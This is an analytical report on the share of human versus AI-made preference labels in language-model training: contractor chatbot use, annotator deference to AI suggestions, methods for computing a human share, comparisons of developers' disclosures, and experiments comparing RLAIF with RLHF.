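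These grades cover all the training content and are a poor guide to openness about labels. DeepSeek has the lowest grades in the table, yet its technical report describes how DeepSeek-V4 judged its own answers. OpenAI's higher-graded filing for GPT-6 Astra contains nothing comparable. The form has no question about who made the preference labels, so OpenAI could complete it fully without disclosing this.

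## Are labels reported as human made without the help of AI?

Labels reported as human are not always made without the help of AI. Companies that supply OpenAI with contractors have fired some of them for using chatbots to do their work. In a 2023 study, about a third of online workers appeared to use a language model for a writing task. Neither fact shows how often this happens with preference labels, but together they suggest treating any reported human share as an upper limit on the share that people made unaided. Annotators can also rely on a model without breaking any rules, if the labelling software shows them its assessment first.

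### The firings at OpenAI's suppliers

*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the technology news site 404 Media on 22 September, is based on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that this happens "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

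Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI. Mercor said its contracts ban using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the firings, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

Mercor's statement fits the contractors' accounts, so there is little reason to doubt that some people did this. It is much less clear how many did. According to one internal document, the projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and "tons" could mean 1% of them or 20%.

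It is also unclear how many preference labels were affected. A week earlier, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) had described contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models. They rate ChatGPT's answers and write critiques of them, checking for flattery among other things. A contractor might choose the rating and have a chatbot write the critique, or let the chatbot do both, in which case the rating would reflect a model's judgment.

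A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A person made those labels without AI, but they don't show what people prefer.

### How often paid workers use AI

The first widely cited measurement is from 2023, when Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise scientific abstracts. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Some Crowdworkers Are Using ChatGPT to Generate Data*, a classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to have been written by ChatGPT, 15 of them with at least 98% confidence.

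A larger study followed a few weeks later on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 161 workers did the same kind of task, with no instructions for or against using AI. The researchers estimated the share of AI-written summaries in three ways and got between 33% and 35%. As a check, they looked at copying and pasting, which the classifier had no data on. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries with pasted text and 9% of the others.

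Newer figures are similar but measure different things. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. The paper also reports its own survey of researchers, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they are better at spotting it or have run more studies. Nine of the 155 researchers who completed the survey said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

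All of these rates are for writing, which takes more effort than choosing between two answers and so gives workers more reason to cheat. Data companies such as Mercor also ban AI use and remove workers they catch, whereas the first Prolific study gave workers no instructions against it. But a current model can choose between two long answers in seconds, and it would pass for a human annotator more easily than the ChatGPT of 2023. *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an article on an Albanian technology site, reports that a New Scientist investigation found that many of the people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots for their tasks, but "many" is not a rate. A third is reasonable for a worked example, but it is not an estimate for preference labels.

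### Why a copied choice is hard to catch

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reports a second experiment, with 720 workers, in which estimated AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI and showed the text as an image to make it hard to copy. Asking workers to summarise "in your own words" made almost no difference.

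Workers' own answers don't reliably identify the rest. Strict checks identified 31 people as AI users, but only 11 of them admitted using AI. Another 31 people whom the checks had missed also admitted it, so either method alone would have missed many users.

The companies working for OpenAI mostly rely on human reviewers to detect AI use. An internal document Cox obtained forbids reviewers to use AI detectors because "they are not reliable". Reviewers look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes, and work finished very quickly. The document tells them to judge the overall pattern and never to explain their suspicions to workers, who could then hide the signs.

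Academic researchers look for much the same signs. Among the 44 who had seen AI use, Velutharambath and colleagues found that 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style, 28 had noticed unusually fast work, and only five had used automatic detectors. Such detectors become much less accurate when someone paraphrases the text or when the subject is unfamiliar, and they perform worst on text that a person and a model wrote together. Some researchers kept the suspect answers, with 27% adding a warning label and 14% giving them no special treatment.

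Workers can avoid the obvious signs of AI use. In excerpts that the forum user Infrapink posted, which appear to come from the New Scientist investigation, a worker called Alice says it is enough to tell the chatbot to leave those signs out, and that "only the sloppiest" users get caught. Another worker, Bob, used AI for training tasks on Outlier, a platform run by Scale AI, and was then promoted to a job that included catching others who did so. He looked for chatbots in screenshots that a program called Hubstaff took at random intervals, but a screenshot of a computer does not show a chatbot open on a phone. In The Guardian's *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, a source at Scale AI says instead that Hubstaff was there to make sure that people were paid correctly, not to "actively monitor" them.

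Preference labels are even harder to check for AI use than written responses, because most signs of AI use are in the writing. A choice of "A is slightly better" looks the same whether a person or a model made it. Unless annotators must also explain their choices, a reviewer can check little besides their speed and their agreement with other annotators.

Speed is weak evidence of whether a worker used AI. In the 720-worker experiment, people who admitted using AI finished 22% faster overall, but the difference was not statistically significant where the researchers had made copying harder.

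Agreement checks can favour annotators who copy a model, because two who copy the same model will usually agree. A rule that keeps the most consistent judgments, like the one NVIDIA used for HelpSteer3-Preference, will therefore tend to keep theirs. Suppose that three people label every pair and each has an independent one-in-three chance of copying the same model. At least one will copy it on 70% of the pairs, and at least two will copy it on 26% (7/27), which makes the model's choice the majority label.

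### Raters who see a model's answer first

Some developers, including Skywork, show their annotators a model's opinion. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check such suggestions. They recruited 2,784 US residents through Prolific and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement to mark as correct or incorrect, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 emissions are indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.

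The suggestions did not really come from an AI. Beck and colleagues prepared them by hand so that they could control which ones were wrong, and they had the right answers from earlier expert work. They also varied three conditions at random:

- Some workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
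- Half of the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Only the other seven tables counted towards the results. Four of them had wrong suggestions and three had correct ones. Workers judged about 67% of these suggestions correctly, but their success depended heavily on the type of suggestion:

| Suggested value | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly |
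|---|---|---|
| Wrong, with a mistyped number | 82% | 18% missed the error |
| Wrong, taken from another year or scope | about 77% | about 23% missed the error |
| Wrong under the definitions in the instructions | 31% | 69% missed the error |
| Correct, but confirming it took specialist knowledge (one table) | 21% | 79% rejected a correct value |

If the four wrong suggestions included one with a mistyped number, one from the wrong year, one from the wrong scope and one that broke the definitions, these figures imply that workers missed roughly a third of the errors. For overall accuracy to be 67%, they must also have rejected about a third of the correct suggestions, mostly in the one difficult table.

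The extra work of typing in the right value made workers reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, so accuracy stayed about the same. The bonus and the quality of the first three suggestions made no clear difference.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall, even after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Sceptics did, however, reject more correct suggestions. These are correlations, and something else about the sceptics might explain their higher accuracy. The other 1,554 workers, who had not taken the survey, performed much like those who favoured AI. A company that hires annotators without asking about their attitudes might therefore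 get a group that accepts too many wrong suggestions.

Because every worker saw a suggestion, the experiment cannot show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused. Someone who misunderstood the definitions might have chosen the same wrong number without help. A supervisor could not have found the mistakes by timing workers either, because they spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not.

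#### Does this apply to preferences?

The emissions task had right answers, which made it possible to count missed errors. Many preference comparisons have no right answer, so when an annotator agrees with a model that answer A is friendlier, it is hard to tell whether they deferred to the model or would have thought so anyway.

Annotators could well defer to AI suggestions more when they label preferences. Workers caught most of the errors they could find by looking at the table, but missed most of those that required applying a definition. Comparing two long answers against pages of guidelines seems closer to applying a definition. Many pairs are also nearly tied, as Meta's annotators found with Llama 2, and a suggestion could easily decide the choice when the annotator has no strong view.

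Annotators may also defer less to AI when comparing answers than participants did in the experiment. People often have an opinion about which answer they like, while few have one about a company's Scope 3 emissions. Disagreeing is also easier, since choosing B takes a single click, just as choosing A does. If annotators had to justify every disagreement, disagreeing would again take extra effort, which discouraged corrections in the experiment.

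Skywork's annotators produced more useful labels with search engines and language models than without them. A model's help can make a label better for training but also less independent as a human judgment.

### Adjusting a reported human share

If a developer reports a human share h, and annotators copied a fraction c of those human labels from a model, the share that people really judged is:

h × (1 − c)

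The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* is a convenient example. Roughly 50,000 of its 82,000 preference pairs had human labels. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA's annotators copied from a model, so the fractions below are purely hypothetical:

| Human labels copied from a model | Labels that people judged | Adjusted human share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 61% |
| 10% | 45,000 | 55% |
| One third | 33,333 | 41% |
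| Half | 25,000 | 30% |

If annotators copied a third of their labels from AI, a dataset reported as mostly human-labelled can become mostly AI-labelled. The human share of Nemotron-4 340B's preference pairs would fall only from 2.2% to 1.5%, but any copied judgments would also have affected the labels from the reward model that NVIDIA trained on the human ratings. For labels made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as InstructGPT's, the share copied was probably close to zero.

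Copying changes fewer labels than the table might suggest, because the annotator would often have made the same choice as the model. Suppose the two would have agreed 73% of the time, as often as InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another. If annotators copied a third of the labels, only 27% of that third, or 9% of all the human labels, would be different. But those 9% would all reflect the same model's preferences. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research that found that people who correct pre-filled labels leave more systematic errors, while people who label from scratch make more random ones. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a reward model can learn a systematic error as if it were a human preference.

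## Can the reported shares be compared, and do they show a trend?

Few of the reported shares are comparable, because developers count different things at different stages of training. Those that are comparable show that models now do part of the labelling that people once did alone, but they don't show that people label less. Between 2024 and 2025, the human-labelled share of the preference pairs used to train NVIDIA's reward models fell from 100% to about 61%, while the number of human-labelled pairs grew roughly fivefold.

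### What two shares must have in common

Two developers can do the same amount of labelling but publish very different totals if one counts pairs and the other counts ratings. Comparing every pair among k answers takes k(k − 1)/2 comparisons, while rating each answer separately takes k ratings, so nine answers produce 36 comparisons or nine ratings. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes the predecessor of HelpSteer2, cites this difference as an advantage of ratings.

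The number of pairs can even fall while the annotation work increases. According to Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer had four answers per prompt and one annotator per answer, so four ratings could produce six pairs. HelpSteer2 has two answers per prompt and an average of 3.41 annotators per answer, so each prompt takes about 6.8 ratings, about 70% more than in HelpSteer, and produces one pair.

Sometimes a reported share is measured against something other than the developer's own data. *ALMA* (2024), on a method for aligning a model with little annotation, reports using less than 1% of the human annotations that conventional training uses. A small training set could be half human-annotated and still fit that description.

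To be comparable, the shares must also describe the same stage of training. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that NVIDIA made 15,588 synthetic conversations about using software tools for Nemotron 3 Nano and 279,116 for its successor. These conversations are SFT examples. Adding them to the 40,476 human-labelled preference pairs in HelpSteer3 would make the human share of the total fall from 72% to 13% with no change in the preference data.

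Some data belongs to two stages. According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report*, during DPO, NVIDIA trained Nemotron-4 both on the preference pairs and to imitate the chosen answers, so each pair also served as an SFT example. Even within one stage, a share of answers can't be compared with a share of labels.

If a developer rejects human and AI labels at different rates, the human share depends on whether it is measured before or after filtering. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 human labels and a million AI labels, then drops half of the human ones and 90% of the AI ones. The human share is 9% before filtering and 33% after. Filtering is common. Chalkidis notes that OpenAI dropped ties for InstructGPT and that Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences in its early work. Label counts also leave out some human work. For example, at least two people reviewed each HelpSteer2 annotation.

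Training may also give some data more weight. During the SFT of Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA first averaged the training error over all tokens, which gave long answers more weight, then switched partway through to an average in which every conversation counted equally. If a person wrote an answer of 200 tokens and a model wrote one of 9,800, the human answer would have 2% of the weight under the first method and 50% under the second.

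Automatic tests need their own category, but they can be hard to separate from AI labels. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a specialist reasoning model whose training prompts were 90% science, 5% maths and 5% programming. NVIDIA scored the programs by running them, but had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, verify the science and maths answers. The share of prompts with AI-supplied rewards is 95% if that verification counts as an LLM judge, and zero if it counts as an automatic test.

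Tracing labels back to their original sources can change a share more than any of these choices, and prompts can be traced back too. NVIDIA grew Nemotron 3 Super's 366,243 financial questions and answers from 565 expert-written questions, or one expert question for about every 648 examples. It can also be unclear which judgments to call human. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic first trained its early reward models on comparisons based on votes from sites such as Stack Exchange and Reddit. People cast those votes, but they were not following Anthropic's guidelines.

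### Three ways to calculate a human share

Let H be the number of labels that people submitted, including any they copied from a chatbot. Let A be the number that models made and V the number that automatic tests made. The simplest share is:

Human share by count = H / (H + A + V)

A share by use gives more weight to data that training uses more. If set i contains Nᵢ labels, of which people made Hᵢ, and its weight wᵢ is the number of times training passes over it, then:

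Human share by use = Σ wᵢHᵢ / Σ wᵢNᵢ

Any extra weight that the training method gives to a set can go into wᵢ as well.

For a share by ancestry, each set gets a value aᵢ between 0 and 1. It is 1 for human labels and 0 for automatic tests. For labels from a model, it is the human share of the preference labels on which that model was trained:

Human share by ancestry = Σ aᵢNᵢ / Σ Nᵢ

If one judge learned from another, the calculation starts with the earlier judge. It can't go back further than preference labels, because every language model learned from human writing, and including that writing would always bring the human share close to 100%.

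Now take an invented assistant trained on 100,000 labelled pairs:

- People labelled 10,000 pairs, and training passes over them four times.
- A reward model labelled 60,000 pairs, and training uses them once.
- Automatic tests labelled 30,000 pairs, and training uses them twice.

The reward model was trained on 7,500 pairs labelled by people and 2,500 labelled by a commercial LLM judge. Nobody outside the company that sells the judge knows who made the judge's own training labels, so the share of the reward model's labels that trace back to people, directly or through the judge, is between 75% and 100%.

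By count, the human share is 10,000 / 100,000, or 10%. By use, it is 40,000 / (40,000 + 60,000 + 60,000), or 25%. By ancestry, it is at least (10,000 + 0.75 × 60,000) / 100,000, or 55%, and could be as high as 70%.

If the developer then has the reward model label 600,000 pairs instead of 60,000 and changes nothing else, the shares move in different directions:

| Method | Human share with 60,000 reward-model labels | Human share with 600,000 |
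|---|---|---|
| By count | 10% | 1.6% |
| By use | 25% | 5.7% |
| By ancestry | 55–70% | 72–95% |

People do the same work in both versions, but a critic could cite the fall to 1.6% as evidence that people no longer matter, and the developer could cite the rise to at least 72% as evidence that human preferences guide the system.

The human share of Nemotron-4 340B's preference data depends heavily on how it is counted. People labelled about 2.2% of the preference pairs. Weighted by how often each pair was used in training, the human share is about 3.8%, assuming that both preference sets contained the human-labelled pairs and that each RPO round was a single pass. If pairs ranked by a reward model trained only on human ratings also count as human, the share is over 50%, because that model ranked most of the pairs.

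The ancestry formula is the roughest of the three. It assumes that every training label influences a judge equally, and it leaves out the judge's instructions and everything the judge learned before preference training. It is useful mainly for showing how much a count omits.

### The published figures side by side

This table covers the main disclosures, with a few from before 2024 as baselines. The Google and Alibaba rows rely on Chalkidis's audit, which is inconsistent about Alibaba. The audit's entry for the Qwen models gives no volume of human preference data, but its summary reports that Qwen 2.5 used millions of pairs.

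| Row | Developer and model | Year | Claim | Unit | Stage | Who or what labelled | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anthropic, Constitutional AI experiment | 2022 | 135,296 human and 182,831 AI comparisons | Pair | Reward model | People for helpfulness, a model for harmlessness | Whether any Claude model used this mix |
| B | Meta, Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 human comparisons | Pair | Reward model | People | Full breakdown of the added public data |
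| C | Google, Gemini 1 | 2023 | "relative preferences over candidate responses" | None given | Reward model | People | Any number |
| D | NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 340B assistant | 2024 | "over 98%" synthetic | Example | SFT and preference training | Models, tests and people | How NVIDIA counted |
| E | NVIDIA, Nemotron-4 340B reward model | 2024 | About 10,000 human-rated pairs | Pair | Reward model | People | Little |
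| F | Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | "most of our training data is model-generated" | Unclear | Post-training | People, for the documented comparisons | Number of comparisons |
| G | Alibaba, Qwen2 | 2024 | Annotators rank answers, and a reward model picks later pairs | None given | DPO | People and a reward model | A reliable number |
| H | Allen Institute, Tülu 3 70B | 2024 | 334,302 pairs | Pair | DPO | Mostly GPT-4o | Labels behind GPT-4o |
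| I | DeepSeek, R1 | 2025 | 66,000 pairs | Pair | Helpfulness reward model | DeepSeek-V3 | Labels behind DeepSeek-V3 |
| J | Apple, second generation | 2025 | "a large volume" of preference data | Not stated | Reward model | People, apparently | Any number |
| K | Skywork, Reward-V2 | 2025 | People checked "fewer than 500K pairs" | Pair | Reward model | People, LLM judges and reward models | Exact number checked |
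| L | Moonshot, Kimi K2 | 2025 | Open and in-house preference datasets | None given | SFT of the critic | Not stated | Size and labellers |
| M | Allen Institute, Olmo 3 Think | 2025 | 200,000 prompts | Pair | DPO | Nobody, as the larger model's answer always won | Labels behind the Qwen3 models |
| N | NVIDIA, Nemotron-Cascade | 2025 | 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 from human-labelled sets | Pair | Reward model | People and other sources | Who labelled the in-house pairs |
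| O | NVIDIA, *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 2025 | HelpSteer3, some LMArena votes and synthetic safety data | None given | Reward model | People and models | Amount of each |
| P | DeepSeek, V4 | 2026 | "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations" | Unclear | Training the model to judge | People, for those annotations | Number and kind |
| Q | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" | None given | Reinforcement learning | Not stated | Number and labellers |
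| R | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | OpenAI and its vendors create data | None given | Not stated | Not stated | Any mention of preference labels |
| S | NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Super | 2026 | "newly collected preference data" | None given | RLHF of one specialist | Not stated | Number and labellers |

Most pairs of rows differ in unit or stage, or lack a number. These pairs can be compared:

| Rows | What can be compared | Result |
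|---|---|---|
| E and N | Human share of the pairs behind NVIDIA's reward models | 100% in 2024, about 61% in 2025 |
| A and I | Human share of helpfulness comparisons behind a reward model | 100% for Anthropic in 2022, apparently none for DeepSeek in 2025 |
| D and H | Human share of preference pairs used to train an assistant | About 2.2% for NVIDIA, none documented for the Allen Institute |
| H and M | Human share of the Allen Institute's DPO pairs | None documented in 2024 or 2025 |
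| B and N | Number of human comparisons behind a reward model, but not their share | 1.4 million for Meta, about 50,000 for NVIDIA |

The 2.2% in row D is the share calculated for preference pairs alone. Row K can't be compared with the other rows. Skywork's annotators checked existing labels, some of which people had made, so the share they checked is not the share made by people.

### Successive models from one developer

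Comparing a developer's successive models is sounder than comparing developers, because the product, budget and definitions are more likely to stay the same. NVIDIA's models allow the best such comparison. Between rows E and N, the share of human-labelled pairs behind its reward model fell by about two-fifths, or by less if people labelled some of the in-house data, while their number rose from about 10,000 to about 50,000. *Nemotron 3 Nano*, from the same month as the Cascade model, describes a judge that may have used up to 180,000 human-labelled pairs, but the human-labelled share of its data is unknown.

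The number of people who labelled NVIDIA's data also grew, from 200 for HelpSteer to about 1,000 for HelpSteer2 and over 6,400 for HelpSteer3. The amount of work grew more slowly, because the average annotator contributed less. HelpSteer2 kept about 64 ratings of single answers per annotator, and HelpSteer3 kept about 19 comparisons.

OpenAI and Anthropic also moved from human labels to a mixture of human and AI labels, but earlier, with GPT-4 in 2023 and the Constitutional AI experiment in 2022. The human share therefore fell at all three developers, though each started at or near 100%, which left little or no room for it to rise. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a later figure that would show whether the share kept falling.

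Meta's figures after Llama 2 can't be used to identify a trend. In June 2024, Wang and colleagues wrote that Meta had reported 10 million samples for Llama 3's SFT and preference modelling combined. Meta used more human comparisons than for Llama 2 only if they made up more than 14% of those samples. For Llama 4, Chalkidis found only a statement that Meta combined "human-generated data from our vendors" with synthetic data to reduce safety risks.

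DeepSeek reported no human choices among R1's 66,000 helpfulness pairs and a "minimal" set of human annotations for V4. These statements probably describe different things, so the apparent increase may not be real. V4's annotations seem to have helped train the judge, and DeepSeek did not say how many human labels had gone into R1's judge. The Allen Institute's documented share was already zero in 2024, so it could not fall further.

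For 2024 to 2026, then, only NVIDIA has two comparable shares that differ, which is too little to establish an industry trend.

### A smaller share of a larger total

A falling human share would not show that people were doing less work, because the total number of labels could have grown faster than the number of human labels. If a developer has 10,000 human labels among 100,000, the human share is 10%. If it later has 50,000 among 10 million, the share falls to 0.5%, even though there are five times as many human labels.

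Prices make this outcome likely. At Lambert's 2026 prices, a developer that split its budget evenly between human and AI labels would get over 100 AI labels for every human one, so the human share of labels would be below 1%. As AI labels get cheaper, that share would keep falling even if the budget for human labels stayed the same.

The number of human labels is a better measure of human work than their share of all labels. Hours or spending would be better still, because near-ties take longer to judge than obvious choices, and a specialist may need much longer to judge one programming answer than a general annotator needs for ten short chats.

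### Who publishes figures

The published figures come disproportionately from developers that use few human labels. Lambert writes that many new teams omit human preference data because it is difficult to collect, and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. The Allen Institute, for example, documents its data in detail but reports no human choices. Large buyers of human labels mostly keep their numbers secret.

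Changes in which developers publish their shares can create an apparent trend even when no developer changes how it labels data. Suppose a large company publishes a human share of 40% in 2024 and a small laboratory publishes 0%, for an average of 20%. In 2026 both shares are the same, but only the laboratory publishes its share, so the published average falls to 0%.

NVIDIA is an exception, as a rich company that publishes a lot, but it had a reason to emphasise synthetic data. It released Nemotron-4 340B partly as a tool for generating such data, and presented the 98% figure as "showcasing the effectiveness of these models in generating synthetic data". This may explain why NVIDIA chose the broad total instead of the lower figure for preference pairs alone, though it doesn't make the 98% wrong.

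### When fewer labels are left to count

Verifiable rewards and distillation make trends harder to measure because they reduce the role of preference labels. Suppose the invented developer, in the original version with 100,000 pairs, uses automatic tests instead of its reward model to judge 50,000 pairs. Only 20,000 pairs now have labels from people or models, and people labelled half of them. The human share of these labels has risen from 14% to 50%, although people added no labels. If the total includes the pairs judged by tests, the human share is still 10%.

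Human labels can also guide less of a developer's reinforcement learning while their share of preference labels stays the same. If that share stays at 50% but preference training shrinks from all of the reinforcement learning to a quarter of it, human labels would guide 12.5% of the reinforcement learning, down from 50%, even though AI labels had not replaced human ones.

There are even fewer preference labels to count when a model is trained by distillation. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* lists the share of prompts that NVIDIA sent to each specialist teacher. The alignment teacher, which NVIDIA trained mainly with RLHF, received 20% of the prompts in the first of two distillation stages and 30% in the second. Based on the batch sizes and number of steps, it received 15,360 of 56,320 prompts across both stages, or about 27%. Most of the others went to teachers for reasoning, software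 tasks and images, which were rewarded mainly for correct answers or completed tasks.

This 27% is an unusually precise measure of how much distillation depended on a teacher trained on preferences, but it does not measure how much of the preference data came from humans. The alignment teacher learned from a judge, which was trained on data whose human share NVIDIA has not published. Preferences could also have reached the final assistant by other routes, because the student and the other teachers came from a model already trained with both automatic tests and a reward model.

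The prompts didn't all have equal influence either. In the second stage, NVIDIA replaced each teacher's probabilities with a blend of 20% teacher and 80% student to keep training stable. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the training signal would be about −3.7 without the blend and −0.22 with it. So a teacher could discourage a bad token much less strongly in the second stage, which had most of the alignment teacher's prompts.

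### What a developer would need to publish

A human share would be usable if the developer published these details with it:

- the number of labels from people, models and automatic tests, with a separate entry for pairs in which the choice of models decided the winner
- whether each label covers a prompt, a pair or a single answer, and how many people or judge runs contributed to it
- the training stage that used the labels
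- the number of labels from each source before and after filtering
- the number of passes over each dataset, any extra weighting and, for distillation, the share of prompts sent to each teacher
- the name of each judge or reward model and the source of its own preference labels, including "unknown" where that is the answer
- whether annotators saw AI suggestions or could use AI tools
- the same figures for the developer's previous model

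## Does a model trained on AI labels differ from one trained on human labels?

In published experiments that change only the source of the labels, models trained on AI labels usually do about as well as models trained on human labels. But the experiments use small models, mostly for chat and summaries, and other models graded many of the results. The labels differ more clearly than the trained models do. People disagree with one another more than AI judges do, and AI judges tend to repeat the same mistakes.

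### The same pairs with different labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) made an early direct comparison. It used public datasets in which people had chosen between two summaries of a Reddit post or two chatbot replies, and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, label the same pairs. The researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a much smaller version of PaLM 2. The prompts, answers and training method stayed the same, so differences between the final models should come from the labels. PaLM 2 Large had not been through reinforcement learning, so earlier preference labels probably had little influence on its choices.

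Human evaluators judged the results:

| Result | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies, which is statistically a tie. The model trained on AI labels did better only on harmlessness, where evaluators rated each reply as either harmless or harmful, so an unhelpful refusal would have counted as harmless.

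Lee and colleagues also read the summaries themselves. The model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, and the one trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind ranking of 70 examples showed no significant difference in quality.

These tests may not be sensitive enough to detect moderate differences between labels. When Lee and colleagues replaced PaLM 2 Large with the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeller, agreement with the human labels on summaries fell from 78% to 63%. The model trained on the smaller labeller's labels still beat the SFT model 68% of the time, compared with 71% before, a drop that could be due to chance. But in another test, labels closer to the human ones produced a significantly better model. Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone.

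In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) made a similar comparison with newer models. They used DPO to train a small Qwen model on Anthropic's 2022 dialogue comparisons, once with the original human labels and once with labels from GPT-4o. They then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare each model's answers with those of the SFT model. The model trained on human labels won 51.0% of the time and the one trained on GPT-4o's labels won 49.2%. For summaries, the figures were 59.4% and 59.2%. With 4,000 test prompts, both gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

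On the dialogue data, neither set of labels made the model noticeably better than it had been before preference training. Xu and colleagues cleaned the human labels by training a reward model on all of them and reversing the 25% that conflicted with its scores. Training on the cleaned labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7%, a much larger change than replacing the human labels with GPT-4o's had made.

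Two sources of preference labels can produce different models only through the pairs they label differently. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) reports a test on such pairs. An automatic score agreed with human choices on about 68% of 5,200 pairs. On the roughly 1,700 others, training with the automatic labels gave better results than training with the human ones. Many of the human choices on those pairs may have been mistakes or close calls.

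Which labels appear to work better can also depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, with 50,000 original labels from Anthropic's dialogue data. In a small human evaluation, people favoured the model trained on the probe's labels when the training method was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO, but favoured the model trained on the original labels when it was DPO.

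### What agreement rates can show

Researchers often defend AI labels by showing that they match human ones. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, had three PhD students and six language models choose between two answers to each of 300 Chinese prompts:

| Who is compared | Range of agreement | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Two students | 76.7–80.0% | 78.4% |
| A student and a model | 74.3–90.3% | 82.9% |
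| Two models | 89.6–96.0% | 92.7% |

The students agreed with the models slightly more often than with one another, and Jin and colleagues conclude that AI labels reliably reflect human preferences. But agreement varied by student. The highest rate, 90.3%, was between one student and DeepSeek V2.5, while another student agreed with the same model 79.7% of the time.

The models' agreement with one another is harder to interpret, because they may agree by being right or by making the same mistakes. A rough calculation suggests that both happen. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that annotators' errors are unrelated. If each annotator is right with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The students' 78.4% agreement then implies that each was right about 88% of the time. To agree with such students 82.9% of the time, a model would have to be right about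 94% of the time. But two models with that accuracy would agree only 88% of the time, and the real figure is 92.7%, which suggests that the models share some errors.

This estimate is imprecise because the sample is small and the students could declare a tie. It also cannot reveal a bias that the students and models shared.

LLM judges are likely to share errors, because language models learn from much of the same text and developers often train them on one another's answers. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three known biases of LLM judges: they favour longer answers, answers from models like themselves, and whichever answer comes first. Jin and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which helps with the order bias but not with the preference for length. If six judges all favour the longer answer, their agreement makes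 the label look more certain without making it more accurate.

Lee and colleagues report that PaLM 2 Large matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, and they note that people match one another on 73–77%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the 78% covers only pairs on which the original annotators were highly confident, and such pairs are easier. Lee and colleagues did not apply this filter to dialogue, where the best AI labels matched the human ones 69% of the time for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

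High agreement also does not guarantee a better trained model. Jin and colleagues found that models trained on their AI-labelled data usually did better than models trained on Huozi-RLHF, a Chinese dataset of human rankings. But the AI-labelled dataset had about seven times as many prompts, the answers in the two datasets came from different models, and other models graded the results, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether AI or people label better.

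### Why more labels cure noise but not bias

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. Noise means random errors, and bias means errors in a consistent direction.

Suppose that people choose the better answer 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. An AI judge is right on 85% of pairs. On the other 15%, the worse answer is longer, and the judge picks it however often it sees the pair. A developer now collects several labels for each pair and takes the majority:

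| Labels per pair | Human majority is right | AI majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 85% |
| 3 | 78% | 85% |
| 7 | 87% | 85% |
| 11 | 92% | 85% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 85% |

With one label per pair, the AI judge is clearly better than a human labeler. Human labels overtake it only when seven people label each pair, and few developers would pay for that given the difference in price. But more labels from the same judge, however many, would not correct the 15% of pairs it gets wrong.

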